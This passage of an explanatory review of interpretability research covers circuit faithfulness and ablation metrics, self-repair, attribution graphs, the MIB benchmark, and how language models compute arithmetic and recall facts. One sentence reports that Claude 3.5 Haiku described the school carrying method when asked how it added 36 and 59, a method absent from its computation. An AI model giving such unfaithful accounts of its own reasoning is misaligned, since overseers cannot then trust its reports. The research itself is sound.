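To test a circuit, researchers run the model on the clean prompt and give everything outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the model's performance that remains:

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted)

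Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, and the circuit alone reaches 3.25. The circuit's faithfulness is then (3.25 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.85. The arithmetic circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B reached 0.96, although they used a slightly different score and replaced activations outside the circuit with averages.

Faithfulness can rise above 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that suppress the right answer. Kisako and colleagues warn that it is also unstable when the model's scores on the two prompts are close. If the full model scores 0.3, the corrupted run 0.1 and the circuit 0.4, faithfulness is 1.5, even though the circuit and the full model differ by only 0.1 logits.

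High faithfulness means that the circuit is sufficient for the task. To test whether it is necessary, researchers have to ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measure necessity as the drop in performance from ablating the circuit, divided by the drop from ablating all the parts under study. If the logit difference falls from 4 to 0 without the circuit, and from 4 to −1 without any of the parts, necessity is 4/5, or 0.8.

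Hanna and colleagues (2025) point out that removing parts one at a time can show which parts are necessary, but not that they are sufficient together. Necessity is also weak evidence of what a part does, because a block that every later layer depends on will be necessary for arithmetic, recalling capital cities and every other task. Since removing any large set of parts does some damage, Li and Subramani compare each circuit to a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks.

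A circuit can do well on necessity but poorly on sufficiency, or the reverse. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner, a method trained to find necessary heads, with Matryoshka Attribution, which is trained to find sufficient parts, on 15 combinations of model and task. JuntaLearner's circuits were more necessary in 12 of the 15, while Matryoshka Attribution's were more faithful in eight.

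### Zero, mean and swapped-input ablation

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the activation. Setting it to zero is the simplest option, but as in the localizer studies, the resulting damage may be unrelated to the task. For example, a neuron whose activation is about 5 on every prompt carries no information about the sum, yet setting it to zero may make the model answer incorrectly.

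Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many prompts, which removes the information that varies from prompt to prompt. The neuron in the example would stay at about 5, and the answer would not change. However, the average of many vectors can be a vector that no real prompt produces.

Swapped-input ablation, which activation patching uses, replaces a part's activation with the one it has on another prompt, so the part at least has an activation that the model really produces. But this measures only the effect of differences between the two prompts. If a head's activation indicates that the prompt is a sum, and both prompts are sums, swapping it changes nothing.

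Hanna and colleagues prefer swapped inputs because they keep activations realistic, but the choice of method does not always change the conclusions. Li and Subramani used zero ablation for their main experiments and reached the same conclusions when they repeated them with averages instead of zeros.

### Backup parts and self-repair

Suppose that either of two heads, A and B, is enough to produce the right answer. The logit difference is 4 with both heads, 4 with only one, and −1 with neither:

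Remove A: 4 − 4 = 0

Remove B: 4 − 4 = 0

Remove both: 4 − (−1) = 5

Both heads appear irrelevant when removed one at a time, although together they account for the entire answer. The reverse experiment reveals them. Restoring only A's clean activation in the corrupted run raises the logit difference from −1 to 4. When the answer requires both heads, removing either one destroys the answer, but restoring only one has no effect. Researchers call removal from a clean run noising and restoration in a corrupted run denoising, and a study that uses only one of these methods will miss some causes.

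When part of a language model is removed, other parts can take over its work. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023) identified "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small, which copy the right name to the end of the sentence. Ablating these heads caused other heads that had done little before to take over. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar self-repair in whole layers, with a later layer compensating after one attention layer was removed. This occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and would encourage backups to form.

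Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much the backups distort the scores in GPT-2 small. Ordinary patching gave the main name movers a score of 0.14 and their backups 0.74, which wrongly ranked the backups higher. The researchers then kept some later parts fixed at their original values during each patch so that those parts couldn't compensate. Averaged over different choices of fixed parts, the main name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

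Backups make a low necessity score hard to interpret, because the model may normally use the circuit but have a substitute for it. Faithfulness tests have less of this problem because they also ablate any backups outside the circuit.

One remedy for self-repair is to patch several parts together. JuntaLearner starts with large sets of heads, learns which sets do the most damage when patched, and gradually reduces their size. This worked better than training on single heads in all three models tested, GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. But its advantage over ordinary activation patching of single heads was small. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 on a necessity score with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.64 for ordinary patching. Keeping all the later heads fixed lowered the scores in GPT-2 and Llama. Self-repair can badly distort the scores of particular heads,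 such as the name movers, but it doesn't make single-head rankings useless.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds an attribution graph for one prompt at a time. The graph's nodes are features instead of heads or neurons, and it shows how the features active on the prompt affect one another and the answer.

The method begins by training a dictionary, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks with few active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the reproduced outputs at that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLP blocks with the dictionary gives the replacement model. In the original work, the best replacement model gave the same next token as the real model only about half the time.

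To trace a particular prompt, the researchers make the replacement model match the real one exactly. At each layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the dictionary's approximation of it. They also copy the attention patterns and rescaling factors from the real model's run and hold them fixed. This makes each feature's input a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. An earlier feature contributes its activation multiplied by a fixed weight, so the relationship is linear and needs no approximation. The researchers then remove the weakest nodes and edges, and test what is left by changing features in the real model.

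An error term appears in the graph as a node with no interpretation. If much of the input to the answer comes from error nodes, the graph shows that they contribute but not what they represent. The dictionary may also compute the right output differently from the MLP blocks it replaces, so the tests on the real model are needed.

The graph can show that a head carried information from "France" to the last token, but it can't show why the head attended to "France", because it treats attention patterns as fixed. In a multiple-choice question, a head may select the right option by attending to its letter, and the graph would then leave out the step in which the model makes its choice. This is a serious limitation for commonsense reasoning, which researchers usually test with multiple-choice questions.

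### How the methods rank on MIB

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a benchmark to compare methods for finding circuits. It has four tasks: identifying indirect objects, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions from ARC. There is no pure test of factual recall or common sense in this part of the benchmark. Each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to the whole model, and faithfulness is plotted against size. The benchmark then computes two numbers:

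- CPR, the area under the curve, rewards circuits that perform the task well.
- CMD, the area between the curve and 1, penalises any departure from the full model, so lower is better.

The table shows CMD for a selection of methods.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
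| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |

EAP-IG was the best method on average. Node circuits did badly partly because MIB counts all of a node's outgoing edges toward a circuit's size. On Qwen, exact patching did far worse than its own approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran exact patching on too few examples, and that scoring each edge separately is a poor way to predict the effect of ablating many together. Circuits found with swapped inputs scored better than those found with averages, but MIB also tests circuits with swapped inputs, which gives the former an advantage.

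The near-perfect arithmetic scores come from only one model because the other two capable models split numbers into digits. The same methods in the same model fell clearly short of near-perfect scores on the harder science questions.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the benchmark that brought moderate gains. One team averaged the scores of several methods, which raised CPR on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small from 1.85 for EAP-IG to 2.43. Such a circuit favours the right answer much more strongly than the full model does, so it describes the model's behaviour poorly. Another team dropped edges that helped on some examples and hurt on others. This gave very low CMD on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B the CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG.

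The two measures also conflict in the 2026 results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report an average CMD of about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka Attribution across 12 combinations of model and task. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits outperformed the full model.

Neither measure shows whether a circuit is specific to its task. In a separate test on Qwen3-1.7B, Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the heads that EAP-IG ranked highest for each of five tasks, including two-digit addition. On four tasks, this did about as much damage as removing the heads chosen by the best methods. For three of the five tasks, however, removing the heads damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the task they were chosen for.

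## Which heads and neurons produce the answer to a sum?

In mid-sized language models, a few attention heads carry the two numbers and the operator to the last token of a sum, where the MLP blocks compute the answer. Stolfo and colleagues traced this route between whole components in 2023, and Nikankin and colleagues traced it to individual neurons in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Researchers agree on the route much more than on how the neurons compute the answer. Some describe a large collection of simple rules, while others describe one method that adds numbers like positions on a clock face.

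### From the numbers to the last token

Nikankin and colleagues found that, on prompts such as "226 - 68 =", the first MLP block of Llama 3 8B has a strong effect at the positions of the numbers and the operator. It adds information about each number to the residual stream. For example, one of its neurons fires for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. The MLP blocks in the second half of the model have their effect at the equals sign. A probe could reliably read the correct answer only at that position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards (these studies number layers and heads from 0).

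Three heads connect the two stages for all four basic operations. Head 21 in layer 16 copies from the first number, head 13 in layer 15 from the second, and head 2 in layer 2 from the operator. The circuit worked as well as before when the researchers blocked earlier heads from moving information into the positions these heads copy from. Each head therefore carries information about only one token, so the model must combine the two numbers after they reach the equals sign.

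Multiplication needed many more heads than addition, subtraction or division. Its circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.90 with 20 heads, while the circuits for the other three operations reached 0.96 to 0.98 with six.

### A bag of heuristics

Very few neurons in each later MLP block matter for the answer. Nikankin and colleagues patched the neurons one at a time at the equals sign and kept the 200 with the largest effects in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of each block. The model still answered correctly when they fixed all the other neurons in those blocks at their averages.

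To find out what the 3,200 remaining neurons respond to, the researchers plotted each one's activation for every pair of numbers from 0 to 300. Many plots showed a simple shape, such as a band or a set of stripes, which corresponds to a rule about the numbers or the result. The researchers called these rules heuristics and sorted them into five types:

- Range: a number or the result lies in some interval, such as 150 to 180.
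- Modulo: a number or the result leaves a certain remainder, as when the first number is even.
- Pattern: the digits match a template, such as a result with 6 in the tens place.
- Identical operands: the two numbers are equal.
- Multi-result: the neuron favours two to four unrelated results (in division only).

Some of these neurons respond to both numbers and directly raise the logits of answers that fit the rule. Others respond to one number and mostly supply information to later neurons.

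The researchers used an automatic procedure to match neurons to rules such as "the result ends in 5". If, for example, 9,000 prompts fit a rule, the procedure took the 9,000 prompts on which a neuron was most active and counted how many fit the rule. For neurons that promote answers directly, it instead ranked prompts by the neuron's activation multiplied by its effect on the correct answer. It labelled a neuron with every rule for which at least 60% of these prompts fit. The procedure labelled 91% of the top neurons.

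That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because each neuron has many candidate rules it could match. The rules cover eleven divisors with all their remainders, overlapping ranges of several widths and many three-digit templates. The researchers also had no independent record of the neurons' true functions, and they chose the 60% threshold after checking errors by hand.

Two ablation experiments give better evidence. In the first, the researchers removed all the neurons with one label, then tested the model on 100 prompts that fitted those neurons' rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on the prompts that fitted, and by less on the others. Accuracy did not fall to zero because each answer depends on several rules and some neurons do not fire on prompts that fit their rule.

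In the second experiment, the researchers used only the numbers in a prompt and its correct answer to predict which neurons the model would need. Removing those neurons lowered accuracy far more than removing equally many heuristic neurons whose rules did not fit the prompt. The same was true of Pythia-6.9B at every stage of training tested, from step 23,000 to step 143,000. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero on sums that the model had answered correctly, so it still relied on the heuristics at each of these stages and had not replaced them with a different method.

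Nikankin and colleagues also examined why the model sometimes fails. Prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons than prompts it got right, although they had expected failures to come from prompts that too few rules covered. On the failed prompts, however, the neurons together added slightly less to the correct answer's logit.

At the level of neurons, the study treats each operation as having its own circuit, because roughly 45% of its important neurons are unique to it. The measurement behind this is an average overlap (IoU) of 54% between the neurons for any two operations. With 3,200 neurons in each set, an overlap of that size means about 2,240 shared neurons:

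2,240 / (3,200 + 3,200 − 2,240) ≈ 0.54

Two operations thus share about 70% of their top neurons. The 45% figure is roughly the share of neurons across both sets that appear in only one. On average, at most about 30% of an operation's top neurons can be unique to it, so the four circuits have more in common than the study's wording suggests.

### The neurons behind 226 − 68

The prompt "226 - 68 =" shows how the heuristics work together. In the first MLP block, the neuron for numbers above 100 should fire at "226", and the neuron for numbers ending in 8 should fire at "68". The three heads then copy the two numbers and the minus sign to the equals sign. In layer 24, neuron 12439 fires because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the tokens in that range. The prompt also matches the pattern for neurons that respond to an even first number.

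Other important subtraction neurons should contribute little here. Neuron 1647 in layer 29 fires when the result is a multiple of 8, which 158 is not, and promotes tokens such as "192", "384" and "96". Neuron 8806 in layer 30 fires when the two numbers are equal, and promotes "0".

Together, these neurons can single out 158, though none does so alone. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logit of every answer from 150 to 180, a second adds 1 to every answer with 5 in the tens place, and a third adds 1 to every answer that ends in 8. Then 157, 168 and 258 each gain 2, and only 158 gains 3.

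A neuron can detect a result between 150 and 180 only if its input already contains something close to the difference between the two numbers. Nikankin and colleagues identify what such a neuron responds to but don't explain how that information gets into its input, which is the question the rival account starts with.

### Fourier features

Zhou, Fu and colleagues found that language models represent numbers partly as waves (*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, 2024). They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260, after which it answered 99.7% of new sums correctly. They then measured how much each layer raised the logit of every possible answer. For "Put together 15 and 93", the MLP block in layer 33 favoured all even numbers, including the right answer, 108. Other layers favoured numbers ending in 8, or all numbers near 108.

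A Fourier transform breaks such a pattern into waves of different periods. A wave with period 2 can peak at every even number, and one with period 10 can peak at every number ending in 8. A wave with period 520 rises and falls once over the range of answers, so it can favour numbers near 108 but cannot separate 108 from 107. Strong short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

Zhou and colleagues then removed either the long waves or the short ones (those with a period of about 10 or less) from the layers' outputs. The table shows the percentage of sums the model still answered correctly.

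| Layers changed | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| MLP | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

When Zhou and colleagues removed the long waves from the MLP blocks, the model usually got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. Removing the short waves from the attention layers instead led to errors of less than 6. They concluded that MLP blocks estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers compute its remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10.

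The waves come from ordinary pre-training on text and are already present in the token embeddings of numbers. A copy of GPT-2-XL trained on addition from scratch had no strong short waves and reached 94.4% accuracy. The smallest GPT-2 reached 54% when trained from scratch, but 100% when the researchers gave it pre-trained number embeddings and kept them fixed.

### The helix and the Clock

The waves suggest a geometric way to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B place numbers on a helix, a curve that circles round while moving steadily in one direction. They describe the vector for a number *a* with nine quantities:

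helix(a) = C × [ a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100 ]

The matrix C converts the nine quantities into a vector as wide as the residual stream. Each period T gives a circle on which the numbers repeat every T steps, and the linear term *a* gives the steady movement.

On the circle with period 10, each step of 1 is a turn of 360/10 = 36 degrees. The number 3 therefore sits at 108 degrees and the number 4 at 144. Adding the numbers means adding the angles:

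108 + 144 = 252 degrees, and 252 / 36 = 7

For 8 + 5, the angles on the circle with period 10 are 288 and 180 degrees, which add up to 468. That is one full turn plus 108 degrees, so the circle gives 3, the last digit of 13. The tens digit must come from the other parts of the helix. On the circle with period 100, a step of 1 is only 3.6 degrees, so 13 and 14 almost coincide, but 13 and 23 are 36 degrees apart. The short circles therefore separate neighbouring numbers, while the long circle and the line separate numbers with the same last digit. Researchers call this method the Clock, a name from earlier work on tiny models trained to add with wraparound.

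Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix with a form of activation patching. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the vector at that number with the helix formula's value for the right one. This raised the correct answer's logit by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 6.13 for a standard method of compressing the vectors to nine dimensions. The helix's nine quantities thus capture most of what the model uses for addition. The helix did less well on other operations. When the model had to multiply by 1.5, the helix gave 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the standard compression.

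In GPT-J, the Clock algorithm has four stages. The model first represents each number as a helix on that number's token. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then copy the helices to the last token. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Twenty of the 448 heads account for 84% of the heads' combined effect. Eleven of these mainly move the helices for the two numbers, five in later layers mainly pass on the sum, and four do both.

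Single neurons follow the same division. About 4,600 neurons, 1% of the total, were enough for GPT-J to solve 80% of the sums. Their inputs rise and fall with the same periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and modelling those inputs with waves preserved about 75% of the performance with the real inputs.

The experiments do not isolate the step in which two helices become one. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP blocks use the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but they could not find this calculation in the model. For 3 and 4 it would be:

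(−0.309 × −0.809) − (0.951 × 0.588) = −0.309, which is cos 252°

The evidence is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for the sum had a smaller effect on the answer than in the other two models.

### Two paths for 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar split between size and last digit in a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they used an attribution graph to trace how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum at something near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This feature promotes answers ending in 5, like an entry in a memorised addition table. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

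When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues found no such procedure in the graph, so the model's explanation is not reliable evidence of how it calculated the sum.

The split resembles the long and short waves in GPT-2-XL, and the last-digit feature resembles a pattern heuristic. But a feature can combine many neurons, so the graph does not show which neurons in Claude 3.5 Haiku perform this computation.

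### One mechanism or several?

The studies that proposed the bag of heuristics and the Clock both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and both found that roughly 1% of neurons do most of the computation, in the later MLP blocks at the last token. Their explanations sound incompatible, since Nikankin and colleagues deny that the models use a general algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark claim to have found one.

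A single neuron can fit both descriptions. Suppose a neuron's input is cos(36° × (s − 3)), where s is the sum. The input is 1 when s ends in 3, 0.81 when it ends in 2 or 4, 0.31 when it ends in 1 or 5, and negative otherwise. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe this neuron as reading the period-10 circle of the sum's helix. The labelling procedure of Nikankin and colleagues would label it a pattern heuristic, because the prompts that activate it most all have results ending in 3. Similarly, neurons that read the waves with periods 2 and 5 look like modulo heuristics, and neurons that read the longest wave or the helix's linear component look like range heuristics.

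The two accounts therefore mostly describe different levels. The helix describes how the model represents numbers, and the heuristics describe which cases each neuron responds to. The ablations are not evidence for one account over the other, because removing neurons that respond to sums ending in 3 should damage those sums on either account.

Some disagreement remains, because Nikankin and colleagues regard waves as only part of the mechanism. A helix does not obviously explain neurons that detect two equal numbers or favour a few unrelated quotients in division, which is consistent with its poorer results outside addition. Nobody has shown how the neurons in these models jointly produce the sum's helix, which would also be necessary to call the whole process an algorithm. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of how language models do arithmetic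 as an open problem.

The accounts also differ on the role of attention. Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention layers find remainders, whereas in GPT-J the MLP blocks build the sum and most of the important heads move the original numbers. This difference may come from how a layer's role is measured. The five GPT-J heads that pass on the finished sum have outputs that favour the right remainders, but they get this information from earlier MLP blocks. Measuring only what a layer adds to the logits would attribute the work of those blocks to the heads. It is unknown whether this explains the result in GPT-2-XL, where extra training on sums may also have changed how attention and MLP layers divide the work.

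### The All-for-One subgraph

Llama 3 8B can wait until the middle of the network before it brings the numbers together. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, asked how much of the traffic between tokens they could block before the model failed at sums such as "42 + 20 - 15". They call what remained the All-for-One subgraph, because one token does all the work that depends on the particular combination of numbers. It has three stages:

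1. Waiting (layers 0 to 14). Each token knows its own value and the form of the problem, but not the other numbers.
2. Transfer (layers 15 and 16). The last token can attend to every other token, and the others can attend only to themselves and the opening marker.
3. Calculation (layers 17 to 31). The last token works alone, and it too can attend only to itself and the opening marker.

To enforce the waiting stage, the researchers replaced each token's vector with its average over many prompts that had the same token in the same place but different numbers elsewhere. The average for "20" encodes its position as the second of three numbers, but contains no information about 42 or 15. Simpler methods, such as inserting the original embedding, reduced performance to zero. Cutting off attention to the opening marker also severely reduced performance, even though the marker contains no information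 about the numbers.

With these restrictions, Llama 3 8B still solved 99.5% of the three-number additions that the full model had solved. On two-number problems, it still solved 99% of the subtractions, 85% of the additions and 71% of the multiplications that the full model had solved. The best restricted versions of Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J still solved only 62% and 65% of additions, respectively, even with seven or eight transfer layers.

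The result supports the route that Nikankin and colleagues found. Mamidanna and colleagues removed heads from layers 15 and 16 one by one. With 59 of the 64 heads removed, the model still had 95.5% accuracy on three-number additions. The remaining five included head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15, which again copied the first and second numbers, and head 3 in layer 15, which copied the third.

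The operator head in layer 2 is compatible with the waiting stage. The prompts used for the averages all had the same operators as the original, so every token already had access to the operation. The experiment therefore shows that the model can wait until layer 15 to use the numbers, but it doesn't test when the model processes the plus or minus sign.

The subgraph works for sums in plain words but fails when the numbers appear in a story or in code. The table gives the percentage of the full Llama 3 8B model's correct answers that the subgraph also gets right.

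| Form of the problem | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 85.4 | 98.7 |
| "The sum of A and B is", or "The difference" | 100 | 100 |
| A direct question | 100 | 100 |
| Word problem about cookies | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Python program | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The full model answers at least 99% of the word problems and programs correctly, so it must use connections that the subgraph lacks. Mamidanna and colleagues attribute the subgraph's failure to the need to understand language or code. The Python prompts, for instance, first assign a value to each variable and then refer to the variables by name. Linking the names to the values probably requires earlier tokens to exchange information, which the subgraph prevents.

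### Symbols, code and word problems

Many of the same neurons produce the answer whether a problem is written in symbols, Python code or words, although the numbers reach the last token by different routes. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared these forms in three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each form and operation, they used attribution patching to choose 2,000 candidate neurons per layer and exact patching to rank them. They then kept the neurons that ranked near the top for all three forms.

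Overlap between the forms was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as the researchers added lower-ranked ones. In Llama 3 8B, the shared neurons were nearly sufficient for addition and subtraction when all other neurons in the later MLP blocks were replaced with averages. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. These tests left all attention heads and the first 16 layers intact, so the results do not conflict with the failure of the All-for-One subgraph.

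Naganna and colleagues next looked for calculations that the model got right as code or as a word problem but wrong in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. For division, it repaired about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but the results from code varied more. Copying random neurons repaired almost none.

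The researchers conclude that the failures come from the wrong activations in a shared circuit, not from using a different one. The repairs are weaker evidence for this than the percentages make them seem. The successful run involved the same numbers and the same answer, and many of the copied neurons raise the logit of that answer directly, so copying them supplies a nearly finished result. The repairs show that late neurons can deliver an answer in any of the three forms, but the original mistake could have arisen earlier, for example in a head that failed to bring over one of the numbers.

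The neurons' functions are also only approximately the same across the three forms. For addition in Llama 3 8B, 54% of the shared neurons had exactly the same heuristic labels in all three forms, and the average over the four operations was 31%. The labels in any two forms still had an average overlap of 0.75. In symbolic addition, the most common labels concerned the digits of the result, followed by its remainder and its range.

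### Heads for particular operations

Some attention heads matter much more for one operation than for others. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, set each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-7B to zero in turn and tested the model on 1,600 two-digit problems. Removing any one of 976 heads lowered overall accuracy by at most 2 points. Only three heads lowered it by 10 points or more, and the table shows their effects by operation.

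| Head removed | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 94.4 | 56.6 | 51.4 |
| Layer 17, head 22 | 42.9 | 72.3 | 50.5 | 48.2 |
| Layer 15, head 9 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 50.9 | 29.5 |
| Layer 14, head 19 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 51.3 | 13.8 |

The head in layer 17 is used mainly for addition and subtraction, and the one in layer 14 almost only for division. No single head had a comparable effect on multiplication. Similarly, Nikankin and colleagues needed more heads for multiplication than for any other operation.

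Yu and Ananiadou also found that the addition head, in layer 17, matters because it activates later neurons that promote the answer. On "3+5=", the most important neuron is number 3696 in layer 28, which promotes tokens including "8", "eight", "VIII" and the French "huit". Its activation falls from 6.21 to 0.95 when the researchers remove the head. Across one-digit additions and subtractions, removing the 99 most important later neurons for each problem reduced the model's accuracy to zero, while removing all the other neurons in the later MLP blocks reduced it by about 4%. The experiments set the head to zero instead of to an average, so some of the damage may come from unnatural activations, but that alone would not explain why removing one head affects addition and removing another affects division.

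Longer expressions show the same grouping. In *Memory or Reasoning?*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) used EAP-IG to find circuits for expressions such as "3 + (6 - 2)" in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The top 1% of edges recovered 85% of the model's performance on average. When Li and colleagues compared the important heads for ten combinations of operations, the overlaps formed three groups: one for addition and subtraction, one for multiplication and one for division.

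A model can have both operation-specific heads and shared neurons. Llama 3 8B has three heads that every operation uses and others that only some use, and its neuron sets for different operations also overlap without being identical. Even within arithmetic, then, the circuits for the four operations overlap only partly.

### Larger models and digit-by-digit answers

The bag of heuristics also appears in Llama 3 70B, the largest open model that Nikankin and colleagues examined. A small set of heads carries the numbers to the last token, where a probe can read the answer starting at layer 39 of 80. Removing the neurons that matched a prompt hurt performance more in the two Llama models than in the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Llama 3 70B answers 97–99% of additions, subtractions and multiplications correctly, but only 73% of divisions. Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models of different sizes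 may learn different methods, and they did not test the Clock on a model this large.

How a model splits numbers into tokens may matter more than its size. Llama 3 treats "158" as one token, so it has to produce the whole answer at once. Gemma 2 and Qwen models write one digit at a time, from left to right. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 9B has a separate circuit for each digit position and a smaller one that may determine whether to add a carry.

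Writing a sum from left to right makes carries difficult. In 445 + 255 = 700, the model must write the 7 first. The hundreds add up to 6, so the 7 depends on a carry from the tens. The tens add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do. According to *Modular Arithmetic*, models work out only one digit beyond the one they are writing, which would not be enough here.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that the model keeps track of the carry as a continuous quantity. They studied Qwen3-4B on 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers. For each digit, they calculated how much the columns to its right contribute, by dividing the sum of the first column by 10, the next by 100, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11:

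14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

In 445 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9 and the units digits to 10, so the carry into the hundreds digit is 9/10 + 10/100, which is exactly 1, rounded down to a whole number. The vectors in the model's last layer changed smoothly with the unrounded quantity, and errors were concentrated where it was close to a whole number. Near a whole number, a small error in the model's estimate can change the carry and make the digit wrong by one.

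Wen and colleagues based this account mainly on probes and maps of the activations, so it describes what the last layer contains better than it identifies which heads and neurons put that information there. They did use the account to correct errors as the model wrote, by checking whether the column sum and carry they read from its activations agreed with the digit it was about to produce.

A transformer can learn to represent carries explicitly if it is trained in the right way. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model trained only on multiplication, with a space before each digit of the answer. The model stores the incoming carry at each space and predicts the next digit from there. According to the paper, this is compatible with large language models using heuristics, because their training data didn't require them to learn a systematic carry.

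## Which heads and neurons recall a fact?

A model can work out a sum from the numbers in the prompt, but to complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", it has to get the answer from its weights. In the best-known account, MLP blocks add information about the company at the position of its name, and attention heads in later layers bring the answer to the last token. That account is based on studies of two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Newer work suggests that many weak contributions add up to the answer, and that some model families rely more on attention.

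### From "Beats Music" to "Apple"

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, divide recall into three steps:

1. Early MLP blocks add many associations with Beats Music to the residual stream at "Music", the last token of the subject.
2. Attention heads bring information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt.
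3. Heads in later layers use the relation to extract "Apple" from the vector at "Music", and add it at the last token.

The first step uses no information about the question, because a head can copy only from earlier tokens and the words about ownership come after "Music". The vector at "Music" therefore has to work for any question about the company, such as who owns it, who founded it or what it makes.

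For each model, Geva and colleagues studied about 1,200 prompts that it had answered correctly. To see what the subject's vector contained, they applied the logit lens to it and took the 50 tokens with the highest scores. For "Joe Montana", GPT-J's list included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". They then measured what share of the 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to almost 50%. For the average of the subject's token embeddings, it was 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the layers add most of the associations.

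The MLP blocks supply most of the related words. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP blocks to zero at the subject's last token reduced the share of related words in GPT-2 XL by about 88%. Doing the same to the attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. Zero ablation can itself cause damage, but that would not obviously explain why zeroing the MLP blocks had a much larger effect.

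When an attention layer promoted the right answer above every other token, that answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, even though the vector was full of related words. The heads therefore do more than pass on whatever is most prominent in that vector.

### Blocking attention

The evidence for the order of the steps comes from an intervention called attention knockout. Before the softmax, the researchers set a head's score for a chosen earlier token to minus infinity. This makes the token's weight zero, so the head can copy nothing from it. They did this for all heads in several neighbouring layers at once: nine in GPT-2 XL (out of 48) and five in GPT-J (out of 28). If they had blocked only one layer, the same information could have passed through the next.

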